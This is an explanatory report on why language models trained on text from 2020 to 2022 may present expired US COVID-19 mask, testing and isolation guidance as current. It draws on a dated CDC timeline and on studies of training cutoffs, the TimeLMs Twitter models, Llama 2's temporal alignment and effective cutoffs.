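# COVID-19 advice from language models after pandemic restrictions ended

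## How the COVID-19 rules rose and ended, and when the models were trained

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. Between 2020 and 2022, governments, news outlets and health agencies published a great deal about masks, distancing, isolation and testing for COVID-19, and the models that developers built in those years learned from it. In the United States, most requirements had ended by mid-2022, and the federal public health emergency (PHE), the declaration behind much of the government's response, expired on 11 May 2023. A model that learned only from text written before a requirement or recommendation ended can still present it as current, and this report calls such an outdated rule or recommendation an expired restriction.

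Researchers have seldom tested directly whether language models present expired COVID-19 restrictions as current. Their evaluations of chatbots on COVID-19 tend to cover vaccines or general questions about the disease, so judging mask or testing advice means relying on related evidence. It also requires knowing when each piece of US guidance began and ended, and when each model's training data ends.

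### How a model learns, and why it stays as it was

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. In post-training, the developer tunes the parameters on example answers and human ratings, which mainly affects how the model answers, including its tone, its caution, and how readily it refers users to a doctor. The developer then freezes the parameters and releases the model, so they do not change when a health agency later withdraws a rule.

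Developers report a model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data. In *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about the Omicron variant. Neither version could describe it, because their training data ended in September 2021 and the World Health Organization (WHO) received its first report of Omicron on 24 November 2021. A gap like this is fairly easy to notice, but an expired rule is harder to spot because the model has an answer that used to be right.

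A model's training text spans many years, and the cutoff marks only where it ends. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Set the Clock* that the web pages models learn from generally do not show when a statement was made, so the data inevitably contain outdated and contradictory claims. They mention several ways to update a model, including further training on new text, editing particular facts in the parameters, and retrieval, which leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model documents, such as web search results, to read before it answers.

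### Rule, recommendation and practice

In a pandemic, "norm" can mean a rule (what the law required), a recommendation (what health agencies advised), or a practice (what most people did), and these changed at different times. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issued both rules and recommendations, sometimes on the same subject and the same web page.

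Federal advice could decide whether a local mandate applied. At a CDC press briefing in February 2022, *Los Angeles Times* reporter Ron Lin noted that Los Angeles County had tied its mask mandate to CDC's recommendations, and asked what would happen to the mandate now that the recommendations had changed. A reader could not tell from the federal text alone which places had made such a link.

### The US timeline

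| Date | What changed | Kind | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2020 | CDC advises cloth face coverings in public where distancing is hard | Recommendation | Six-foot distance |
| 1 February 2021 | CDC order requires masks on public transport and in transport hubs | Rule | Mask and distancing advice elsewhere |
| 13 May 2021 | CDC tells fully vaccinated people they can drop masks and distancing | Recommendation | Travel masks, pre-flight tests, local laws |
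| 27 July 2021 | CDC again advises indoor masks for vaccinated people in areas of substantial or high transmission, and for everyone in schools | Recommendation | Travel masks, pre-flight tests |
| 27 December 2021 | CDC cuts isolation from ten days to five, followed by five days in a mask | Recommendation | Indoor mask advice |
| 25 February 2022 | CDC limits its advice on universal indoor masks to communities at a "high" level | Recommendation | Travel masks |
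| 18 April 2022 | A federal judge strikes down the travel mask order | Rule | Advice to wear masks on public transport |
| 12 June 2022 | CDC ends the test requirement for flights to the US | Rule | Advice to test before flying |
| 11 August 2022 | CDC eases its six-foot and quarantine advice | Recommendation | Five-day isolation |
| 11 May 2023 | The PHE expires | Legal basis for several measures | Five-day isolation |
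| March 2024 | CDC replaces five-day isolation | Recommendation | Advice to stay home when ill |

CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) described coverings as an additional, voluntary measure for places such as grocery stores and pharmacies, and stressed that keeping six feet apart still mattered. It asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators to health workers. That request was out of date by the February 2022 briefing, when a CDC official named N95 and KN95 respirators as a good way to get fit and filtration.

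In May 2021, CDC's *Interim Public Health Recommendations for Fully Vaccinated People* (2021) loosened federal guidance, allowing vaccinated people to resume activities without masks or distancing and to skip testing after most exposures. They still had to follow federal, state, local and tribal laws and the policies of businesses and workplaces. Even vaccinated travellers had to wear masks on planes, buses and trains, and air passengers from abroad needed a negative test or proof of recovery.

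Eleven weeks later CDC partly reversed itself, after preliminary evidence that vaccinated people who caught the Delta variant could pass it on. The August version of CDC's *Interim Public Health Recommendations for Fully Vaccinated People* (2021) advised them to wear masks indoors in public wherever transmission was substantial or high, and to get tested three to five days after close contact with a case. It also recommended masks for everyone in schools. PBS's *Why the CDC recommends wearing masks indoors* noted that the change moved US advice closer to WHO's. The May and August pages have the same title and a similar format but give opposite advice on indoor masks, so a model trained on both would need to connect each to its date. A model whose training text ended in June 2021 would have been too lax by August, so old text does not always make a model's advice too strict.

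As Omicron spread, CDC (2021) shortened isolation, the separation of people with a confirmed infection, saying that most transmission happens in the one or two days before symptoms start and the two or three days after. The same statement revised quarantine, which applies to people who have had contact with an infected person and may not be infected themselves. Those without a recent vaccination or booster were to stay home for five days and then wear a mask for five more. People with a booster could wear a mask for ten days instead of quarantining.

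The largest change to everyday mask advice came in February 2022, when CDC (2022) introduced "community levels", a new measure of risk that combined new hospital admissions, the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, and new cases. At the low level, the agency asked people to keep up with vaccines and test if ill. At the medium level, it suggested that people at high risk talk to a doctor about precautions. It recommended indoor masks for everyone, including in schools, only at the high level. At every level, it still advised people with symptoms, a positive test or a recent exposure to wear a mask.

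Science News' *How to interpret the CDC's new mask guidelines* reported that in the last full week of February, 91 percent of US counties had substantial or high transmission, the old threshold for masks, while only 37.3 percent counted as high risk under the new scheme. The sudden drop came from the new criteria, not from a decline in the virus. A model could therefore have correct case counts and still give the wrong mask advice if it lacked the new threshold.

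### How the travel rules ended

The travel mask order was the most visible federal rule. Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Tampa, vacated it nationwide on 18 April 2022 in a lawsuit by the Health Freedom Defense Fund, a nonprofit group. The Transportation Security Administration stopped enforcing it the same day, as Schlangenstein reported in *U.S. stops enforcing mask rules on planes* (2022). On 29 April another court in the same Florida district upheld the order, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *CDC Travel Mask Mandate Litigation* (2022), but CDC still did not enforce it. In 2023 an appeals court threw out Mizelle's judgment and told the lower court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing remained to decide, according to Justia's *Health Freedom Defense Fund, et al v. President of the United States* (2023). The appeals court's decision did not bring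 the mandate back, though someone who read only about that step might think it had.

Local mask rules ended at different times. On 19 April 2022, according to the Miami Herald, New York City's transit authority still required masks and Massachusetts had taken a similar position, while New Jersey's trains and buses had dropped the requirement and Amtrak had made masks optional. Most airlines dropped their mask requirements immediately. Foley & Lardner's *No More Masks on Public Transportation (For Now)*, a law firm's note to employers, said that few mask or vaccine mandates remained in the country by then, and that the main exception for masks was health care.

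CDC continued to recommend masks on public transport after the requirement to wear them ended. A copy of its *Order* from 20 September 2022 opens with a notice that the order is no longer in effect and that the agency still recommends masks on indoor public transport. Further down, the page still includes the old wording that all passengers "are required to wear a mask over their nose and mouth". Anyone who copied only that passage would have copied a rule that had ended five months earlier. CDC's *Wearing Masks in Travel and Public Transportation Settings* still carried the recommendation in December 2022, so a chatbot would have been correct to say that month that CDC advised masks on trains, but wrong to say that the law required them.

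CDC (2022) also ended the pre-flight test requirement for passengers to the US, citing vaccines, treatments and widespread immunity, but it still recommended a test no more than three days before departure. In August CDC (2022) revised its recommendations for individuals and households at each community level when it eased the six-foot and quarantine advice.

### What people did

Survey data on what people did is less complete than the record of the rules. *Quantifying Media Influence on Covid-19 Mask-Wearing Beliefs* (Rabb, Nadgir and colleagues, 2024) cites Pew Research surveys that asked Americans whether they regularly wore masks in stores and businesses. In June 2020, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they did. By February 2021, the figures were 90% and 83%. Opinion remained more divided on other measures. That month, 93% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought it necessary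 to avoid large gatherings.

These are self-reports, and the series stops three months before CDC first told vaccinated people that they could take their masks off, so it shows the rise in mask-wearing but not the decline. An Associated Press poll from April 2022, quoted in ASIS International's *No Mask?*, found that 56% of Americans favoured requiring masks on planes, trains and public transport and 24% opposed it, but the poll measured support for a rule, not how many people wore masks. The end of a habit also leaves little trace in text, because people rarely write about no longer wearing a mask to the supermarket, while court rulings and CDC notices are published with dates.

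### What ended on 11 May 2023

The Secretary of Health and Human Services had declared the PHE in the winter of 2020. It supported emergency funding, free test coverage from insurers, and some federal powers, such as requiring laboratories to report test results. These arrangements lapsed or began to wind down when the PHE expired. The requirement that foreign air travellers show proof of vaccination ended the same day, according to UCF Global's *New COVID-19 Requirements for Incoming Foreign Nationals*, a notice from the University of Central Florida.

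The declaration's expiry had little effect on mask rules. CDC's travel mask order would have lapsed with it, as the Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023) explains, but the order had not been enforced for almost thirteen months. CDC's recommendations did not depend on the declaration. The agency advised five days of isolation until March 2024, when it began telling people to stay home until their symptoms were improving and any fever had gone, so a chatbot that gave the five-day advice in the summer of 2023 was up to date.

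Other countries changed their rules on their own schedules, and CDC warned passengers on its travel pages that a destination might require a test even when the US did not. WHO ended its international emergency on 5 May 2023, six days before the US emergency expired.

### Where the models' text stops

Wang and colleagues give September 2021 as the training cutoff for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the versions of ChatGPT they tested. OpenAI later moved the cutoff. In *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, Koh, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) report a cutoff of January 2022 for GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT on 18 October 2023. Both dates come from medical researchers who used ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues give September 2022 for Meta's Llama 2.

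| | September 2021 | January 2022 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor masks, vaccinated people | Advised where transmission is substantial or high | Same | Advised for everyone only at the "high" community level |
| Masks on planes and trains | Required | Required | Advised |
| Isolation after a positive test | Ten days | Five days, then five in a mask | Same |
| Test before a flight to the US | Required | Required | Advised |
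| Federal emergency | In force | In force | In force |

The September 2021 training cutoff came shortly after the CDC restored its advice to wear masks indoors, which it had relaxed in May. A model that answered from the latest guidance in its data would have told vaccinated users to wear masks indoors in much of the country and told every air passenger that the law required one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months after the travel mask order ended.

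Moving the training cutoff four months later, to January 2022, added text about Omicron and the shorter isolation period but not the community levels, which came soon after. The mask advice in the newer text was therefore almost the same as in the older text. In the December 2021 statement, CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, was still urging people to wear masks indoors in areas of substantial and high transmission and to test before gatherings. That advice was 22 months old when Koh and colleagues questioned ChatGPT.

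Llama 2 had the best chance of the three models of giving up-to-date advice, because its training cutoff came after the travel ruling, the end of the pre-flight test and the August 2022 revisions. Only the end of the emergency and the 2024 change to isolation came later. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that when answers to a question change from year to year, Llama 2's replies best matched the answers for 2019, so a late cutoff does not guarantee up-to-date answers.

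## Twitter models retrained every three months in 2020 and 2021

A single model such as Llama 2 shows the effect of only one training cutoff. Tracking how a habit appears in a model and later disappears requires several versions of the same model, each trained on text that ends at a different date. *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) describes such a series, built by researchers at Cardiff University, the University of Porto and Snap Inc. They trained a model on tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months through 2020 and 2021. They did this partly because popular language models of the time predated the pandemic and would have captured little of what "COVID-19" or "lockdown" meant.

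### How the researchers built the series

Loureiro and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Given a sentence with one word blanked out, RoBERTa uses the words on both sides to assign a probability to everything that might fill the gap. It does not write replies as a chatbot does. They first trained it further on 90 million tweets, which took about fifteen days on eight graphics processors. Every quarter after that, they resumed training where it had stopped, on 4.2 million new tweets, so each update added less than 5% to the tweets the model had already been trained on.

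The researchers sampled ordinary conversation on Twitter, not just tweets about COVID-19, by searching for the most common English words at points five minutes apart, day and night. They left out retweets, advertisements and posts with links, and dropped the most active 1% of accounts as probable bots. Leaving out links probably removed many posts from news outlets and health agencies, so the models learned mostly from people writing about their own lives. In this report's terms, the training text is closer to practice than to rules or recommendations.

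### Filling in the blank

To show what the models had learned, Loureiro and colleagues gave each one the same unfinished tweets and listed its three most likely words. For "I keep forgetting to bring a ___", the model trained on data up to March 2020 produced "bag", "purse" and "charger". "Mask" came first in the models from the second and third quarters of 2020. It dropped out of the top three in the fourth quarter and had not returned by the end of 2021.

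Many state and local mask mandates were still in force when "mask" dropped out, and the federal order for planes and trains had not yet begun. In the Pew surveys, more Americans also reported wearing a mask in February 2021 than in June 2020. The most likely explanation is that people tweet about forgetting a mask while carrying one is still new to them, and stop once it is routine. If so, the model's predictions reflected what people found worth mentioning, which can change long before a rule does.

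The models' top prediction for the blank in "So glad I'm ___ vaccinated" was "not" through 2020, "getting" in the first quarter of 2021, and "fully" for the rest of that year. This order fits the vaccine rollout, and the CDC also used the phrase "fully vaccinated" in its May 2021 guidance.

The model cards, which are the pages Cardiff's research group publishes with its models, give different results for the mask sentence. Cardiff NLP's *Twitter December 2020 (RoBERTa-base, 107M)* still lists "mask" first for the fourth quarter of 2020, with a probability of 8.1%. The group ran the same sentences on its models from March, June and September 2020, March, June, September and December 2021, and March and September 2022.

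| Tweets up to | Top three for "bring a ___" in Loureiro and colleagues | "Mask" on the model card | Likeliest word before "vaccinated" on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | bag, purse, charger | Not in top five | not (57%) |
| June 2020 | mask, bag, purse | First, 13.3% | not (53%) |
| September 2020 | mask, bag, purse | First, 18.1% | not (55%) |
| December 2020 | bag, purse, charger | First, 8.1% | not (42%) |
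| March 2021 | purse, charger, bag | First, 7.6% | getting (43%) |
| June 2021 | bag, charger, lighter | First, 6.3% | fully (45%) |
| September 2021 | charger, bag, purse | First, 6.8% | fully (39%) |
| December 2021 | bag, lighter, charger | First, 4.8% | fully (33%) |
| March 2022 | Not covered | Second, 4.6% | fully (34%) |
| September 2022 | Not covered | Not in top five | not (60%) |

The paper and the cards match on the vaccination sentence in all eight quarters of 2020 and 2021, but differ on the mask sentence in the last five. The cause may be formatting, since the examples in the project's code repository, Cardiff NLP's *TimeLMs*, have a space before the final punctuation mark and those on the cards do not. In the mask sentence the blank is right before the full stop, so the extra space could matter more there. This explanation is a guess, but the mismatch is a reminder that a top-three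 list from one short sentence is weak evidence.

The cards are more informative because they include probabilities. "Mask" rose from outside the top five to 13.3% after a single update and peaked at 18.1%. It lost more than half of that in the next three months, then declined more slowly. It kept a narrow lead until the end of 2021 and left the top five somewhere between March and September 2022, around the time the travel order ended. The March 2022 model in the table and the September 2022 model belong to parallel series, though. Starting with the first quarter of 2022, the group updated the September model's series with 15 million tweets a quarter instead of 4.2 million, so the larger amount of new text may have sped up the change.

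By September 2022 the model's most likely words for both sentences resembled those of March 2020. The association it had learned from a few million tweets weakened as it was trained on later ones, without anyone removing it by hand. Versions whose training stopped earlier did not change, so the September 2020 version still gives "mask" a probability of 18.1%. Most people use a model only after its training has ended, when its associations no longer change.

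These models predict which words are likely in a tweet, and their predictions are not advice. The models are small, were not post-trained on example answers, and cannot answer a question about whether to wear a mask on a train. The authors chose the sentences as illustrations.

### How quickly the models fell behind

For a broader measure, Loureiro and colleagues used pseudo-perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts a whole collection of text. They hid each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct one when it could see the rest of the tweet. The score is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

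PPPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | rest of the tweet) )

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, it would score 4. A lower score is better. The researchers set aside 300,000 tweets from each quarter for this test and kept them out of the training data.

A model typically scored almost 10% worse on tweets from a year after its training ended than on tweets from its last training quarter. The model trained on tweets through the first quarter of 2020 scored 4.521 on tweets from that quarter and 5.140 on tweets from the last quarter of 2021, which is 13.68% worse. Each retrained model scored between 2% and 4% better on the newest quarter's tweets than the model from three months earlier. The largest gain came from adding tweets from the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter of the pandemic.

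Part of the loss occurs because some quarters are harder to predict than others, not because the models are out of date. Even a model trained on tweets from all of 2020 and 2021 did worse on the last quarter of 2021 than on the first quarter of 2020. Comparing models on the same tweets avoids this problem. The oldest quarterly model scored about 1% worse than the newest one on tweets from the first quarter of 2020, and about 15% worse on tweets from the last quarter of 2021. Some of that gap exists because the newest model was also trained on more tweets in total.

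Loureiro and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from newer tweets and how much from more tweets. They gave one model twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021, so that it had as many tweets as the fourth-quarter model but none as recent. On fourth-quarter tweets, the extra text improved the score from 4.565 to 4.534, while the fourth-quarter model reached 4.463. By that comparison, roughly 30% of the improvement came from more text and the rest from newer text.

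*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a cleaner design on news and scientific abstracts. It compared two copies of a model trained on equal amounts of text, one with text only up to September 2017 and the other with text from 2018 and 2019 included. On articles from 2018 and 2019, the older copy's perplexity, a measure closely related to the one used for the Twitter models, was 6% to 16% worse depending on the collection, and the gap widened month by month. Performance worsened most on names and numbers. Text on politics and sport went out of date faster than text on lifestyle, and pandemic rules belong partly to both politics and daily life. Making the model larger did not solve the problem, and a smaller model with recent text could beat one 60% larger without it.

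### Updating compared with training once

The quarterly method is unusual because developers of large models generally pretrain on text from many years mixed together. Loureiro and colleagues tried a small version of that too, training the 2019 model once on all 33.6 million tweets from 2020 and 2021. The quarterly series was trained on the same tweets in eight instalments.

| Tweets from | Updated every quarter | Trained once on both years |
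|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 4.467 | 4.319 |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 4.455 | 4.297 |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 4.263 | 4.219 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 4.381 | 4.361 |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 4.402 | 4.404 |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 4.463 | 4.489 |

The model trained once was better on older tweets, by more than 3% in the first half of 2020. The updated model caught up in the third quarter of 2021 and was slightly better on the most recent tweets. The differences are small, and the paper calls for more analysis, but they are in the expected direction. A model trained in order sees the newest text last, so that text should influence it most, whereas training on everything at once treats a tweet from April 2020 like one from December 2021.

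The mask sentence shows the same tendency. Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-2021-124m* reports that the model trained once gave "mask" a probability of 8.4%, against 4.8% in the quarterly model whose training data ended on the same date. A year later, Cardiff NLP trained two models, each trained once, on tweets from 2018 to 2022. *Twitter 2022 154M (RoBERTa-large, 154M)* reports that the larger model still ranked "mask" first, at 10.5%, eight months after the travel order ended. *Twitter 2022 154M (RoBERTa-base, 154M)* reports that the smaller model ranked it third, at 4.5%, behind "charger" and "lighter". Both models were trained on the same tweets, so the difference must come from the models, but one pair is too few to say whether larger models generally keep such associations longer.

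Updating the models did not cause serious catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities when a model learns new material. The last quarterly model predicted tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the model trained only to that point (4.467 against 4.521, where lower is better). When a sentence gave no hint of its date, the updated model leaned less strongly towards the pandemic, but it could still predict pandemic text when the surrounding words called for it. This would be useful for health advice, since people may ask what the rules were in 2020 as well as what they are now.

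New models were promised every three months, but the list in the repository stops at December 2022, five months before the public health emergency expired. None of the models was trained on text from after the emergency, so the series cannot show how much of the pandemic's language would have remained by then.

### Whether newer text is enough

Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) also argue for updating models in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*. They studied systems that detect COVID-19 misinformation, using more than two billion tweets collected over 25 months. They argue that some facts expire, and that each wave of new claims is abundant only briefly before another replaces it. They warn that if researchers pool such text without dates, an average can hide a clear rise or fall. They report that detectors built from dated, regularly refreshed data did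 significantly better than those trained on a fixed collection.

Models can also be updated much more often than once a quarter. Lazaridou and colleagues adjusted their older model's parameters with a few small training steps as it read the test articles. Its perplexity on words that had recently become common fell from about 110 to 66. Its perplexity over all words barely changed, from 22.45 to 22.17, because most language does not change in two years. They also found that the model predicted a new word far better the second time it appeared in an article, provided the first appearance was still within the text the model could read. The model could then copy the word without any change to its parameters, which is also the idea behind retrieval.

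*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024), which shares an author with TimeLMs, reports less encouraging results. It tested models on five tasks with tweets, including recognising names, detecting hate speech and classifying sentiment. Performance on tweets from a later period fell in hate speech detection and in the tasks that involve names, but not significantly in topic or sentiment classification. Further pretraining on text from the later period did not make the models adapt better.

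This is consistent with the lower pseudo-perplexity in TimeLMs, because pseudo-perplexity measures only how well a model predicts words. To perform a task such as detecting hate speech, a model also needs labelled examples, and in this kind of test those come from the earlier period. Old examples in post-training could limit a chatbot in the same way. If a developer added text from 2023 but kept example answers from 2021 that told users to mask indoors, the chatbot could still give the old advice. Ushio and Camacho-Collados did not test health advice, so it is unclear how far their result applies to chatbots.

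## Llama 2 and other open models: which year their answers come from

Llama 2's answers best fit the facts of 2019, about three years before its training text ends, whereas the Twitter models followed the newest tweets. Llama 2's training text does cover the pandemic, but a tendency towards older text probably favours expired restrictions, because the oldest writing about COVID-19 dates from the years when most of them applied.

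### Scoring one answer against 24 years

Zhao and colleagues needed questions whose correct answers keep changing to find which year a model's answers match. They collected 17,932 Wikipedia tables with entries for every year from 2010 to 2023 and had GPT-4 write questions from them. After removing near-duplicates and questions with fewer than five different answers between 2000 and 2023, they had 20,148 questions, with an average of 15.6 answers each. They checked 200 by hand and judged 185 correct.

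One question asks which team won the UEFA Europa League, a European football competition. The answer was Chelsea in 2019 and Eintracht Frankfurt in 2022. The researchers did not tell the model which year they had in mind. They compared its answer with the correct one for each year separately, using the F1 score, a standard measure of word overlap:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

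Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. "Chelsea" scores 1 against the 2019 answer and 0 against the 2022 answer. "Frankfurt" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half against the 2022 answer, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Averaging each year's scores over 9,000 test questions produces a curve that peaks at the year the model's answers fit best.

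The researchers also recorded each answer's highest score against any year's correct answer, which shows whether an outdated answer had ever been right. The largest version of Llama 2 scored 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 on this best-year measure. The best-year score is generous because a question with 15 past answers gives the model 15 chances to match one. The model's training text covered only part of 2022, but that explains little of the gap, because it scored 19.8 against the answers for 2021.

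### Naming the year, and fine-tuning to it

The simplest remedy is to put a date in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "As of year 2022, the answer is". They also showed it five sample questions with their 2022 answers, without naming the year. For comparison, they gave the model five sample questions whose answers never change, such as the capital of France.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. They used 5,000 questions with 2022 answers and no dates. They chose questions for which the model's sampled answers were already close to correct, so that the training would mostly bring out facts the model had already learned. In a variant they called adaptive, each training example used the answer from the most recent year for which the model seemed to know it.

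| Llama 2, largest version | Score on 2022 answers | Score on 2021 answers | Best-year score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Year 2022 named | 24.4 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| Five examples with 2022 answers | 27.6 | 22.8 | 53.6 |
| Both | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned adaptively | 25.7 | 23.5 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the 2022 score by 62% in relative terms, so the model had learned many newer facts that it did not normally use. Even so, the 2022 score of 27.9 was only half the model's best-year score, and many answers remained out of date. Prompts that pointed to 2022 also lowered the best-year score a little, so a few more answers had never been right in any year. Adding a date to a question about isolation rules therefore improves the chance of a current answer but does not guarantee one.

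Two control runs suggest that the dates of the example answers matter. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model towards the present. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older collection of questions and answers, moved it towards 2017, which fits the earlier concern about old example answers in post-training. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 given ordinary post-training to follow instructions, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers, slightly below the untreated model.

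These are short factual questions in English, and none asks for advice. There is also evidence that a date in the prompt has a limited effect. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding the year a model treats as the present. One was to ask it directly, and the other was to have it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and find the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became likelier than "was" or "were". Naming a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of 351 trials but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. A chatbot could therefore give today's date correctly and still write as if it were an earlier year.

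### The version of Wikipedia a model matches best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for this kind of lag. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model's knowledge most resembles. This date can differ from the developer's stated cutoff and between sources within the same model.

Their method relies on Wikipedia's editing history. They took 5,000 of its most edited pages and collected a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every copy. A model that mostly learned from a 2019 version of the page on Liverpool should predict the 2019 wording more easily than the 2022 wording. For each month they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores, averaged the rest, and rescaled the averages:

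relative perplexity of a month = (P − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

Here P is the month's average perplexity. The effective cutoff is the month where the result is zero. The curves are often shallow, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating the date as a range of months. The method did not depend on model size in the two families they tested, and about 100 pages were enough to reproduce the trend.

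The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from that month. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training text, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. Llama 2 and Mistral, whose developers have not released their training data, also had effective cutoffs much earlier than their release dates. Gemma, from Google, had an effective cutoff around 2021.

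Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to newer models and set the results beside their verb test.

| Model | End of training text | Best-matching Wikipedia month | Year implied by verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |

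Across 13 models, the Wikipedia method's estimate of when the training text ended was off by 2.71 years on average, and the verb test's by 0.85 years. The two methods measure different things, so a model can match the 2019 version of Wikipedia while writing about 2022 in the present tense. Its advice on masks could be closest to yet another year, which neither the stated cutoff nor these tests can identify.

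### Why newer web crawls bring older text

Most of the models with early effective cutoffs were trained largely on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected in successive sweeps. A 2023 sweep picks up whatever is online, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other websites made years before and never updated. Cheng and colleagues found versions dating back to 2016 in such material. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were from before 2023, even though the developers had added a complete 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

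The second cause is that developers usually delete repeated documents, but their programs miss many near-copies. In the text used for one of the Falcon models, Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in the numbers of their footnotes. RedPajama's text contained ten copies of an article on the actor Adam Sandler. Old versions therefore accumulate, while the newest version, which few websites have had time to copy, may appear just once.

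Removing duplicates more thoroughly does not necessarily solve the problem. The builders of the Pile deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When researchers trained a model on a version of the Pile without the repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from the web then made up a larger share of its training text for those pages. Deliberately repeating the newest text can help a model as much as deleting the old text.

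Outdated health guidance probably persists in later web crawls, as old versions of Wikipedia articles do. The CDC revised its pages as its advice changed, but schools, employers and local health departments copied that advice onto their own sites, and many had little reason to update it. A 2023 crawl could include a 2021 workplace mask policy that nobody had taken down. This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues studied only Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles.

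### What this implies for questions about COVID-19

The wording of the question probably determines whether the lag produces pre-pandemic habits or pandemic rules. If someone in the summer of 2023 asked an open model how to host a dinner for eight people, the answer would probably suit 2019, because people have written about dinner parties for decades and almost all of that text concerns menus, seating and allergies.

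Suppose the same person asks how to host a dinner for eight people safely with COVID-19 around. Naming the disease rules out nearly everything written before 2020, but leaves a great deal of text from 2020 and 2021 on eating outdoors, keeping households apart and testing before gatherings. A question that doesn't name the disease may still lead the model to text from those years, because "mask" and "train" rarely appeared together in American advice before the pandemic.

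An example with made-up numbers shows how large the imbalance could be. Suppose that 45% of a model's text about COVID-19 is from 2020, 35% from 2021, 15% from 2022 and 5% from 2023. These percentages are illustrative, and no measurement lies behind them. Take a restriction that health agencies advised from the start of 2020 until the end of April 2022, and assume that the 2022 text is spread evenly over the year. A third of it then falls within the first four months:

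45% + 35% + (4/12 × 15%) = 85%

About 85% of the text would come from the period when the advice was in effect. For a model with Llama 2's cutoff, which excludes text from after September 2022, the share would be about 93%. If the developer included everything written after April 2022 three times, as the Pile does with Wikipedia, that period's share of the full collection would fall from 85% to about 65%.

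The 85% overstates support for the restriction, because some writers opposed it and others were only reporting case numbers. Text written after April 2022 can also repeat the old rule, even if only to say that it has ended.

### Why a model does not simply follow the share

A model's answer depends on the wording of the question, not just on the proportion of training documents that support each side. A question about the rules in April 2020 and one about the rules today can therefore get different answers from the same training text. This is why Zhao and colleagues obtained higher 2022 scores when they named the year. Some of the text also includes dates, which lets the model connect a rule to a period.

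A model's answers also depend on how the program chooses words. Many tests have the model pick the most likely word at every step. If the model gave the old advice a probability of 85% and the new advice 15%, such a test would show the old advice every time. If the probability of the old advice fell only from 55% to 45%, the test could switch entirely to the new advice.

Post-training can also override the most common year in the pretraining text, at least for a question as narrow as the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this in the OLMo2 models, whose training text is public. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining text and 2010 in the second. Before post-training, the models gave answers for the current year that averaged between 2011 and 2016 and varied with the wording of the question. After tuning on a relatively small set of example answers,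 in which 2023 was the most common year, two sizes of the model gave 2023 for every wording.

### Evidence that models can match recent opinion

If post-training has that much influence, models might express current attitudes despite being trained on older text. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports evidence of this. The researchers selected 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three rounds of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and democracy. They had models estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, then compared those estimates with the survey results. The estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the most recent round.

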